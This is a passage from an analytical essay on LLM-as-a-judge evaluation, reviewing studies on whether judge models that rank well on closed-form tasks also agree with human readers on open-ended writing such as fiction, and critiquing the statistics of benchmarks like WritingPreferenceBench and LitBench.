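A better reason for optimism is that people can put much of what they like into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that share in seven fields, including mathematics, coding, short fiction and humour. It used 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, taken from choices people had already made, such as merged code, accepted papers, book deals and upvotes.

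They trained models to predict these choices from different kinds of information. The most restricted model received only the results of programs that check a text, for example by counting how many failing tests a code change fixes. A second model also received a language model's scores on written criteria, and the full model received the text as well. In coding, mathematics, law and journalism, programs and written criteria together accounted for at least 85% of the preference that the full model could predict. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they accounted for 61–85%.

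So a developer could describe to a judge most of what is predictable about preferences in fiction, but that takes more work than telling the judge to consider creativity. Spangher and colleagues searched for criteria that predicted known choices and then fitted weights to those criteria.

### Why they might not

In the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, a judge uses cues to infer something it can't observe directly. A cue's validity is how well it tracks that thing, and its utilisation is how much weight the judge gives it. A judge can go wrong by relying on invalid cues, ignoring valid ones, or taking a valid cue as evidence of the opposite.

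Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open-weight models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Simple word statistics separated the two kinds of text well, and so did classifiers trained on the models' internal states. The models did not separate them well in their own answers, and often rated human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts.

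Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled examples from news texts to the fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but were reversed on chat messages. Detecting an author is a different task from judging quality, but this is a clear case of training on correctly labelled examples of one kind of text making a model worse on another.

Coherence could mislead a judge of fiction in a similar way. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) analysed 1,471 stories and the judgements of 101 readers, who ranged from business students to literary critics. They measured 17 features of each story and trained a separate classifier for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer.

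One group of readers, mainly lay people, gave more weight to sentence complexity, vocabulary and readability, while the other, mainly experts, gave more weight to range of themes, rhythm and changes of feeling. The human-written stories that experts favoured also scored lower on local coherence, a measure of how closely neighbouring sentences are related in meaning. A judge that rewards every sentence for following smoothly from the last would mark those stories down, though the same criterion would work well for a proof. Lay readers and experts mostly read different stories, which may explain part of the difference between the groups.

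Preferences for ordinary chatbot answers vary too. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted linear models to two datasets of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of choices between assistant replies, clear, distinct sections were one of the strongest predictors that people would like an answer. In SHP, which comes from Reddit, the strongest predictor was that the text conveyed surprise. The datasets differ in their contributors as well as their questions, so the task may not explain the whole difference. In a closer comparison, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that the weight people gave to features of an answer changed with the type of request. Participants shared these changes, so they look more like a change of criterion than noise.

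Presentation can strongly affect which answer wins even when people do the judging. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Chatbot Arena. After controlling for which models wrote the answers and for other measured features, it found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into roughly 53 to 47. A similar advantage in variety of vocabulary raised the odds by 17%. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. In exploratory analyses by task, code blocks were associated with losing in writing but with winning in mathematics, although the mathematics estimate was uncertain.

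Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that the adjusted rankings were better measures of capability, so we can't tell from their study whether presentation distracted the voters or whether they were right to value it. When validating a judge, whether presentation should count depends on the criterion. A judge that favors bold text as the crowd does will agree with the crowd's votes, but may be no use for predicting which story a magazine editor would buy.

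Written criteria don't fully capture what people prefer. Spangher and colleagues found that the part their criteria missed tended to be larger in fields where more people took part in the judging. When they made a preference model rely more on the criteria, it lost some of what it had learned beyond them. They claim only that several other explanations fail, not that the missing part is tacit knowledge, which people share but struggle to express. Whatever the explanation, a judge that follows the written criteria perfectly could still miss this part of people's preferences.

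### Three readers and three stories

Even a well-defined group of readers may not have a single ranking for the judge to match. Suppose three readers agree on how three stories rank in plot, humour and prose, scored from 3 for the best to 1 for the worst.

| Story | Plot | Humour | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost story | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Comedy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Romance | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Three readers compare a ghost story, a comedy and a romance. One reader cares only about plot, one only about humour and one only about prose. The ghost story beats the comedy by two votes to one because it has the better plot and prose. The comedy beats the romance on plot and humour, and the romance beats the ghost story on humour and prose. Each reader's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, which social choice theorists call the Condorcet paradox.

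No single score can represent these preferences, because the ghost story would need a higher score than the comedy, the comedy a higher score than the romance, and the romance a higher score than the ghost story. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that such cycles are the only obstacle as long as no vote is tied. Without a cycle, the majority's choices form a ranking from best to worst, and any scores that decrease down that ranking will represent them.

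A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the votes above gives all three stories the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although each vote was two to one. If the comedy is used as an anchor instead, the ghost story comes first and the romance last, even though most of the readers prefer the romance to the ghost story.

It's hard to say how common such cycles are among real readers. When Liu and colleagues simulated random mixtures of the six possible orderings of three responses, about 6% of the mixtures produced a cycle. They also prove that if readers draw their orderings independently at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, even when some responses are moderately more popular than others. Real readers share many tastes, so cycles are probably rarer than this suggests. Cycles on individual prompts may also cancel out in a ranking of models,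 because the ranking averages over many prompts.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) analyses a problem with averaging. A vote records which answer someone preferred but not how strongly. Suppose 60% of readers prefer model A by a gap of 2 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and 40% prefer model B by a gap of 8. The first group chooses A 88% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins about 53% of the votes. But the average gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 8 = −2, which favours B.

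Aiyer and Shao show that one can recover readers' average satisfaction by asking the same person to repeat the same comparison, and that the number of repeats needed grows only slowly as the models get closer. Crowd votes rarely include such repeats. Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data averaged fewer than three votes per user. Anyone validating a judge on stories therefore has to decide whether it should predict which model most readers choose or which gives readers the most satisfaction on average, because these can be different models.

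### The condition for transfer

Once the criterion is fixed, a judge's ranking transfers if the cues it uses put the models in the same order as the criterion does. To make this concrete, let *x<sub>ik</sub>* be how strongly model *i*'s answers show cue *k* on average, let *w<sub>k</sub>* be the weight the judge gives that cue, and let *v<sub>k</sub>* be the weight it has in the criterion. If the weighted cues simply add up, the judge ranks models *i* and *j* correctly when these two sums have the same sign:

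$$\sum_k w_k\,(x_{ik} - x_{jk}) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_k v_k\,(x_{ik} - x_{jk})$$

Suppose model A leads model B by 2 points on smoothness and trails by 1 on originality. A judge that gives smoothness a weight of 1 and originality a weight of 0.2 prefers A by 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. For travel advice, readers might use weights of 1 and 0.5 and prefer A by 1.5, so the judge picks the right model even though its weights differ from theirs. For short stories, readers might use weights of 0.3 and 1 and prefer B by 0.4, so the judge ranks the models in the wrong order. If A also led on originality, the judge would be right in both cases.

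Whether a judge validated on closed-form questions also works on open-ended tasks therefore depends on the models being compared, as well as on the judge and the task. A judge could separate strong models from weak ones on any kind of prompt and still fail to rank the best few reliably, because they are more likely to have different strengths.

A judge and human readers will tend to rank models similarly when the models differ widely in ability, so the best evidence for transfer would be a judge that agreed with skilled readers on stories from models with about the same accuracy on closed-form questions. The judge's verdicts should also change when someone damages a story, for example by giving a character knowledge she could not have, but not when someone only changes the layout. It would count against transfer if the judge's ranking on stories followed the models' accuracy in mathematics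 while the readers' ranking did not, or if removing the formatting changed the judge's ranking but not the readers'.

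## Studies that apply the same judge to several task types

The most direct test of transfer is to keep the judge and procedure fixed and change only the task. Several groups have run similar experiments, but they usually changed something besides the task.

### Twenty language tasks

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human annotators on 20 datasets containing over 70,000 items. The tasks included judging grammar, translations, summaries, dialogue and toxic messages. The models received the same instructions as the annotators where these were available. Most tasks called for a label or a score rather than a choice between two answers, so the study is only indirect evidence about pairwise judging.

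Agreement varied widely across datasets. GPT-4o's kappa on labels averaged 0.28 (standard deviation 0.32), and its Spearman correlation on scores averaged 0.50 (standard deviation 0.21). The table gives kappa for the two LLMBar rows and Spearman correlations for the rest. The last column covers the six models that nearly always gave a usable reply.

| Dataset | What people judged | GPT-4o | Range over six models |
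|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural | Which of two outputs follows an instruction | 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.84 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | The same, with a wrong output designed to fool a judge | 0.58 | 0.06 to 0.58 |
| ROSCOE, GSM8K | GPT-3's reasoning on school mathematics | 0.82 | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| ROSCOE, DROP | GPT-3's reasoning about a passage | 0.57 | 0.21 to 0.59 |
| ROSCOE, CosmosQA | GPT-3's reasoning about everyday situations | 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.57 |
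| ROSCOE, e-SNLI | GPT-3's reasoning on whether one sentence implies another | 0.49 | 0.09 to 0.49 |
| Recipe generation | Machine-written recipes | 0.78 | 0.32 to 0.78 |
| Persona Chat | Replies in a conversation with an assigned persona | 0.22 | −0.02 to 0.22 |

The four ROSCOE rows make the fairest comparison, because experts did all the rating and GPT-3 wrote all the reasoning. The six models' correlations with the experts' ratings were at least 0.68 on mathematics and at most 0.59 on the other three tasks. This supports the idea that models judge best where they can check each step. But GPT-3's mathematical reasoning may also have varied more in quality, and correlations are higher when good and bad work are further apart.

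LLMBar shows that a judge's performance can drop sharply on harder examples of the same type of task. When the wrong outputs were designed to be tempting, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.84 to 0.58, and the smaller Mixtral-8x7B's fell from 0.54 to 0.06.

Bavaresco and colleagues found that all the models agreed better with non-experts than with experts on scored tasks, and better with people's judgements of human-written text than of machine-written text. Both findings are discouraging for using a model to rank other models' stories as an editor would, but they are hard to separate from the effect of the task. Non-experts rated the two sets of everyday human dialogue, where GPT-4o did well (0.69 and 0.66), while professional translators rated many of the machine translations, where GPT-4o mostly did worse.

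Whether a task is open-ended does not predict well how closely the judge agrees with people. Many different recipes can be acceptable, yet GPT-4o's scores for recipes correlated with human scores at 0.78. On Persona Chat, the dataset closest to roleplay, the correlation was only 0.22, but that dataset has just 60 items. Correlations were also consistently low for ratings of how engaging a reply was, which matters in both roleplay and fiction.

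The human ceiling is uncertain for some of these datasets. The study estimated it by comparing each annotator's ratings with the combined ratings of all annotators, including that one. If three people rated at random, each person's ratings would still correlate at about 0.58 (1/√3) with the average of the three. On Topical Chat, another dialogue dataset, the estimated ceiling is 0.56, and a separate measure of agreement between annotators is close to zero. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.26 there may reflect the lack of a shared human standard more than a failure of the model.

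### Objective and subjective benchmarks

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed one of these confounds by having the same 12 graduate students rate every task. The students and six models scored 25 items from each of six benchmarks. This study also used scores rather than pairwise choices.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC). For a single rater, it is

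$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

where the numerator is the variance between items, and the other two terms are the variance from raters being generally harsh or lenient and from everything else. The results below are for a scale of 0 to 5. The last column is the average difference between the people's mean score and the models' mean score, as a share of the scale.

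| Benchmark | Task | ICC of the 12 people | ICC of the 6 models | ICC between people and models | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 10.2% |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 13.0% |
| MoralChoice | Moral decisions | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 9.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 15.7% |
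| SummEval | Summaries | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 10.0% |
| MT-Bench | Mixed chat prompts | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 8.5% |

The models appear to agree with people on objective tasks and not on subjective ones, but lower agreement, as measured by the ICC, doesn't always mean that their scores are further apart. MT-Bench has the lowest ICC between people and models and also the smallest average difference between their scores. This is possible because the ICC also depends on how much the items differ. If the variance between items is 4 and the other two terms in the denominator add up to 1, the ICC is 0.8. If the variance between items is only 1, the ICC drops to 0.5, although the raters disagree just as much.

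Closeness between the items is probably not the whole explanation, because people could still tell the MT-Bench items apart. The human ICC of 0.90 is for the average of 12 raters, which is more reliable than an average of six. Adjusted to six people, it is about 0.82, compared with 0.63 for the six models. The gap is wider on summaries, at 0.87 for people and 0.57 for the models.

The benchmark labels don't match the distinction between closed-form and open-ended tasks. The two "objective-like" benchmarks cover similarity and toxicity, and neither involves a solution that can be worked out. Agreement on TruthfulQA, where answers can be true or false, is about as low as on summaries. MT-Bench includes mathematics and coding as well as writing and roleplay, so a sample of 25 items has only about three per category.

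A low ICC can also understate how well a model would work as a pairwise judge, because a model that scores every answer one point too high has a lower ICC but still prefers the same answers. Inconsistency across scoring scales is harder to dismiss. When Li and colleagues had each model score the full benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, the average ICC between a model's scores on the different scales was 0.96 for MoralChoice but 0.74 for MT-Bench.

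### Misleading labels on explanations and stories

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) used pairwise choices on 100 pairs of human-written explanations from ELI5, a dataset of Reddit answers, and 100 pairs of human-written short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. The researchers gave the texts false labels, such as dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped the labels while keeping the texts in the same order. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the judge chose the first text when that text had the favoured label than when the second text had it.

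| Favoured label / other label | GPT-4o, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 / 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human / unknown source | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human / language model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Language model / unknown source | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The preference for human authors was stronger for stories, but the preference for recent texts was stronger for explanations, although the abstract describes these biases as especially pronounced for stories. It is also more reasonable to value recency in an explanation, since a scientific account from 1950 may well be out of date. Whether a label is a fair clue can therefore depend on the task.

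With 100 pairs, only large differences between tasks can be distinguished from chance. A 14-point shift has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points if 14 verdicts moved towards the favoured label and none moved away, or about 10 points if 22 moved towards it and 8 moved away. Even with the smallest possible margins, GPT-4o's shifts of 7 points for explanations and 14 for stories are too close to tell apart. Gemini's shifts of 6 and 22 points are probably different, while GPT-4o's shifts of 30 and 16 are borderline.

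The two sets of pairs also differed in ways other than genre. Across the six conditions that used human, model and unknown labels, GPT-4o chose the first explanation about 45% of the time but the first story about 70% of the time. Either it had a stronger position bias on stories or the first stories were better. Marioriyad and colleagues never swapped the order of the texts, so their results cannot distinguish the two. They also did not compare the verdicts with human choices, so they measured how easily labels sway a judge rather than how accurate it is. On both tasks, the judges never mentioned the labels in their written reasons.

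### Repeating the same comparison

A judge may also contradict itself when nothing in the prompt has changed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and the pairs were deliberately close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's most common verdict on a question, averaged 13.6%. The category averages below come from the published results for each question.

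| Category | Questions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 | 39% | 22% |
| Reasoning | 3 | 11% | 32% |
| Writing | 3 | 28% | 13% |
| Mathematics | 3 | 20% | 20% |
| Ethics | 2 | 0% | 27% |
| Extraction | 3 | 4% | 20% |
| Instruction following | 3 | 18% | 2% |
| Hard or ambiguous | 4 | 6% | 5% |
| Knowledge | 3 | 1% | 0% |
| Roleplay | 2 | 0% | 0% |

Yagubyan describes instability as concentrated in subjective categories, but this depends on counting coding and reasoning as subjective. Writing and mathematics have almost the same average instability across the two judges. Instability averages 13% for the seven questions on writing, roleplay and ethics, compared with 17% for the fifteen on coding, reasoning, mathematics, extraction and knowledge.

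The differences between categories were not statistically significant for either judge (p = 0.07 and 0.25). Category accounts for 31% of the variance in flip rates, but with so few questions, randomly shuffled labels would account for about 18%. There were also only two roleplay questions, so the results are weak evidence about roleplay in general.

The study measures how stable the judges' verdicts are, but it has no human verdicts to check their accuracy against. On one writing question, GPT-4.1-mini chose answer A all 50 times, while GPT-4o-mini chose B more often than not. The perfect stability on roleplay may not be a good sign either. Both judges always chose A, and the paper uses "A" both for GPT-4o-mini's answer and for the answer shown first. If it means the answer shown first, the judges were choosing by position alone, which would produce a flip rate of zero regardless of the answers'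 quality.

A judge's verdicts on individual prompts can change at random without changing the overall ranking. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two models on the same 50 prompts ten times, at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Its verdict was the same in all ten runs for 40 of the prompts and varied for the other ten, but the same model won overall in every run.

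### Newer judges and finer categories

Few comparisons across task types use current judges, and those that do are small. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.1 on pairs of answers with a known preferred answer, taking the majority of three verdicts. Both judges picked the preferred answer in 75% of 40 pairs of general assistant replies. On 20 mathematics pairs, GLM-5.1 was right 70% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 50%, so the researchers chose GLM-5.1 as their main judge. But a score of 50% on 20 pairs is compatible with a true accuracy from about 30% to 70%, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is worse at judging mathematics than general assistant replies.

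*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) includes writing as a separate category, but its judges are two small, older models that scored each answer on its own. Their scores correlated with human ratings as follows.

| Category | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Instruction following | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
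| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Qwen was far better than Llama at judging mathematics but no better at judging writing, so choosing between them by their mathematics results would not have produced a better judge of writing. Llama was more repeatable, giving exactly the same score in 97.3% of repeated evaluations, despite its near-zero correlation on mathematics.

Even coding is not always closed-form. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) used developers' preferences as the criterion instead of whether the code passed tests. In small samples of 30 examples that other people also judged, their majority choice matched the developer's own choice 83% of the time for code completion, 70% for coding by chat and 67% for requested edits. The automated judges did worse than people on all three. The level of human agreement to compare a judge against therefore depends on the kind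 of request and on what counts as better, not just on whether the task is coding.

Current models also have trouble with close cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GLM-5.3 was right on 96.7% of all items in a classification task but on only 62.3% of the ambiguous ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 96.5% and 70.2%. If one benchmark contains more ambiguous items than another, the same judge can score much lower on it even if the type of task makes no difference.

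### What else changed with the task

None of the four main studies isolates task type from everything else that could affect agreement.

| Study | Answer length | Difficulty | Annotator expertise | Closeness of the items or pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bavaresco and colleagues | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Li and colleagues | Varies | Varies | Same 12 students | Varies |
| Marioriyad and colleagues | Not matched | Not matched | No human verdicts | Not matched |
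| Yagubyan | Not matched | Not matched | No human verdicts | Close pairs throughout |

Despite these problems, the studies agree that a judge's reliability changes with the task, and that a judge can be good at one task and poor at another. Common ranking methods do not allow for this. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley-Terry model by giving each judge *k* a reliability γ<sub>k</sub>:

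$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

In one panel of eight judges, the reliability estimates ranged from 0.05 to 3.5. If two models' scores differed by 0.5, the least reliable judge would choose the stronger model 51% of the time and the most reliable judge 85%. But each judge has only one estimate for all tasks, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A judge that is reliable on mathematics but erratic on fiction would receive an intermediate estimate, so its verdicts on fiction would be given too much weight.

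The studies give less support to a simple split between closed-form and open-ended tasks. Judge models agreed well with people on recipes and badly on TruthfulQA, and repeated verdicts were about as unstable on mathematics as on writing. Agreement was highest where the judges had something definite to check, such as a step in a calculation or an explicit instruction, and where one answer was clearly better. Both conditions can hold for stories, but this is least likely when two strong models have each written a competent one.

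## Evidence from creative writing

Two large tests on creative writing gave very different results for zero-shot judges, which had not been trained on examples of the choices they had to predict. On LitBench, the best of these judges agreed with Reddit readers on 73% of pairs of stories. On WritingPreferenceBench, 14 judges agreed with trained annotators on an average of 54% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

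### Judges and reward models

Both benchmarks also test reward models. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then use it in place of people to judge answers when they train other models.

The older kind reads one answer at a time and outputs a score, *r*. In training, it sees one answer that people chose and one that they rejected, and the developer adjusts it to reduce this penalty:

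$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with answers in place of models. The penalty is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points and 2.13 when it trails by 2. A score-only model gives no reasons for its preference and can't reproduce a cycle like the one among the ghost story, the comedy and the romance.

Generative reward models read both answers together and write their verdict as text. Some only name the winner, while others write an analysis first. Those that write an analysis work much like an ordinary judge, except that their developers have trained them to predict preferences.

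### Pairs without obvious mistakes

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which tests whether models can recognise better writing when neither text contains an error. Two writing instructors drafted outlines for 51 kinds of text, from poems and martial-arts fiction to advertisements and product manuals. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts, which both instructors checked. Twenty language models then wrote five answers to each prompt.

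An automated screen removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the prompt. Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, trained for eight hours and then scored the remaining answers from 0 to 3. A score of 3 meant creative and fit to publish, 2 meant competent but predictable, 1 meant formulaic, and 0 meant unusable.

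A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same answer, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts did not differ greatly in length or any other confounding feature. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

The two-out-of-three rule excludes little, since three people choosing between two answers always produce a majority unless someone scores both equally. The score gap is a stricter requirement. In English, the preferred answers averaged 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6. Ying and colleagues measured agreement between annotators during their training but don't report it, so the ceiling set by human agreement is unknown.

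The answers in each pair also differ in more ways than the paper claims. The scoring guide lists writing in the wrong language among the faults that earn a 1, and 1 was the median score of the rejected Chinese answers. Annotators also had to consider whether a text met the prompt's requirements. Some answers may therefore have been rejected because of a mistake. The preferred English answers averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although much of this gap comes from a few very long texts (the medians are 962 and 792). Judges tend to like longer answers, so the difference in length should have helped them pick the preferred answer if it had any effect.

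Other researchers already rely on these labels. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* takes 263 of its pairs from this dataset.

### Judges that disagree with the annotators

Ying and colleagues asked 14 judges to choose the better text for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The judges averaged 53.9%, which the paper describes as statistically indistinguishable from chance, but their individual results don't look like guessing.

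| Judge | English (1,200 pairs) | Chinese (600 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| o4-mini | 56.6% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3% | 52.0% |
| o3, high effort | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 46.4% | 50.5% |

About 95% of the time, a judge guessing at random would score within about 3 points of 50% on the English pairs and within about 4 points on the Chinese pairs. Of the 28 results (14 judges in two languages), 14 are above that range, 9 are inside it and 5 are below it. Doubao-1.5-Pro's English score is 13 standard errors above chance. On the Chinese pairs, o3 scored 42%, nearly 4 standard errors below chance.

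The most likely explanation is that some judges have preferences similar to the annotators' and others have partly opposite ones. But Ying and colleagues don't report showing the pairs in both orders. If the preferred answer appeared in one position more often than the other, position bias alone could push a judge above or below 50%.

Results by genre make opposed tastes more plausible. The table below averages the 14 judges' scores, leaving out roleplay. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs per genre, but it can be inferred from the percentages. For example, every judge's score on Chinese poetry is a multiple of 1/11. With roleplay included, the inferred counts add up to exactly 1,200 and 600.

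| Genre | English pairs | Average accuracy | Chinese pairs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional documents | 242 | 62% | 107 | 46% |
| Promotional texts | 227 | 60% | 118 | 38% |
| Non-fiction | 128 | 56% | 59 | 61% |
| Fiction | 321 | 53% | 172 | 66% |
| Humour | 205 | 49% | 109 | 45% |
| Poetry | 25 | 65% | 11 | 56% |
| Scripts | 23 | 32% | 11 | 62% |

All 14 judges scored above 50% on Chinese fiction and below 50% on Chinese promotional texts. Judges that were guessing would not all lean one way in one genre and the opposite way in the other. In English, the judges did slightly better on promotional texts than on fiction. The two languages had different prompts and different annotators, so the data can't show whether the language, the texts or the people caused the reversal. The judges seem to share preferences that match one group of annotators on one kind of text and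 conflict with another group on another kind.

Ying and colleagues also stress how much each model's accuracy varies between genres, but some of their most striking numbers rest on very few pairs. The abstract's range of 18.2% to 81.8% comes from Chinese poetry, where one reward model chose correctly on 2 of 11 pairs and another on 9. A 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 11 runs from 5% to 48%. Ying and colleagues say that every category has at least 20 pairs in each language, but 51 categories would then need at least 1,020 Chinese pairs, and there are only 600.

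The difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro's results for English poetry (80%) and English scripts (35%) is more convincing. The intervals, about 61–91% and 19–55%, don't overlap. But these are the highest and lowest of eight genres, and picking out the extremes exaggerates the difference.

As a judge, o3 ranked models well on Remeli and Hardt's closed-form questions, but on these writing pairs it agreed with the annotators less often than chance. The comparison isn't exact, because Remeli and Hardt measured rank agreement, while Ying and colleagues measured pair-level accuracy. Ying and colleagues could have used their data to check whether each judge ranked the 20 writing models as the annotators did, but they report no such ranking.

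### One model behind the 81.8%

According to the paper's abstract, generative reward models that reason before choosing reach 81.8%, compared with 52.7% for score-only models. Its conclusion is that judging creative work may require intermediate reasoning, but the full results support this much less well.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Score only | 46.8% | 53.5% |
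| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Score only | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Score only | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Score only | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasons first | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasons first | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasons first | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The 81.8% is one model's score in one language. The six scores of the three reasoning models average about 65%, and the 14B model does no better in English than the score-only RM-Mistral-7B. Reasoning doesn't seem to explain the high score, because zero-shot judges that reason at length should then have done well too, and Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy (0.08). RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B may well have learned something useful that the others lack, but the experiment doesn't show what.

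The results also show signs of errors. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, and the same average and standard deviation. Only their scores on functional documents differ, at 48.0% and 49.0%. Two different models would almost never match this closely, so most of one row is probably a copy of the other. Leaving out one of the two rows only raises the score-only average from 52.7% to 53.5%. The likely error matters more for the claim that the 27B model is no better than smaller ones, because that claim partly depends on scores that may be wrong.

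RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's score of 85.9% on English scripts is also odd, since the closest possible scores with 23 pairs are 82.6% and 87.0%. The paper's discussion gives the best bilingual reward model's accuracy as 62.5%, which contradicts its table. Somebody should rerun the best model before anyone relies on the 81.8%.

AceMath-7B's developers built it to evaluate mathematical solutions. Its Chinese score of 53.5% is within the range expected from guessing, and its English score may belong to another model. On this evidence, skill at judging mathematics did not help it judge writing.

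Ying and colleagues argue that reward models rely on detecting objective errors, because they reach 95% accuracy on RewardBench, an older benchmark of safety, factual and instruction-following pairs, but only 52.7% on the paper's writing benchmark. This compares a strong result on one benchmark with an average on another, and the two benchmarks use different pairs and labels. To test the explanation, researchers would need to keep the prompts and annotators the same and leave errors in half the pairs.

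### Stories with votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses readers' votes instead of annotators' judgments. Its stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from prompts and readers upvote the ones they like. The test set contains 2,480 pairs of stories posted since 2023, averaging about 550 words per story.

The researchers kept only stories with at least 10 upvotes. In each pair, the winner had to lead by at least a quarter of its own upvotes, and it had to have been posted later, so that it couldn't win just by having more time to collect votes. The longer story won in 65% of the resulting pairs, so the researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

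Each judge saw every pair in both orders and wrote an explanation before choosing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most accurate at 73.1%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 (71.0%), GPT-4.1 (70.2%), and o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3 (both 70.0%). Small open-weight models did worse, with Llama-3.1-8B at 58.1%.

Fein and colleagues then trained reward models on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum. A score-only model based on Llama-8B reached 78%, and so did a generative model that named the winner without explaining its choice. Training on these pairs therefore let a small model outperform much larger zero-shot judges.

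The choice of instructions may have helped the judges match the votes. The researchers wrote six versions and, for each model family, chose the one that was most accurate on 500 training pairs. Three of the six asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit rather than which was better. A judge given one of these instructions could do well by knowing what the forum likes.

### What votes measure besides quality

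Upvotes don't record a direct choice between two stories, because a reader may see only one of them or vote for both. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that humour, posting time, social dynamics and the writer's reputation can also affect the totals. When they read 50 pairs themselves, they found that winning stories often had a surprising twist or a good joke, while losing ones often felt dry or confusing.

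They also trained a simple linear model on recognisable features of the stories, and it predicted 61.2% of unseen choices. Inner reflection by the main character, stories that refer to themselves, and witty dialogue made a win more likely. Sustained first-person narration and long explanations of an invented world made it less likely. An editor might care about some of these features, but others may just reflect this forum's taste.

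Small vote totals add noise to LitBench, where the closest pairs have 14 upvotes against 10. If each of those 24 votes were equally likely to go to either story, the split would be at least that uneven 54% of the time. Many losing stories have close to the minimum of 10 upvotes, although the winners often have far more than 14.

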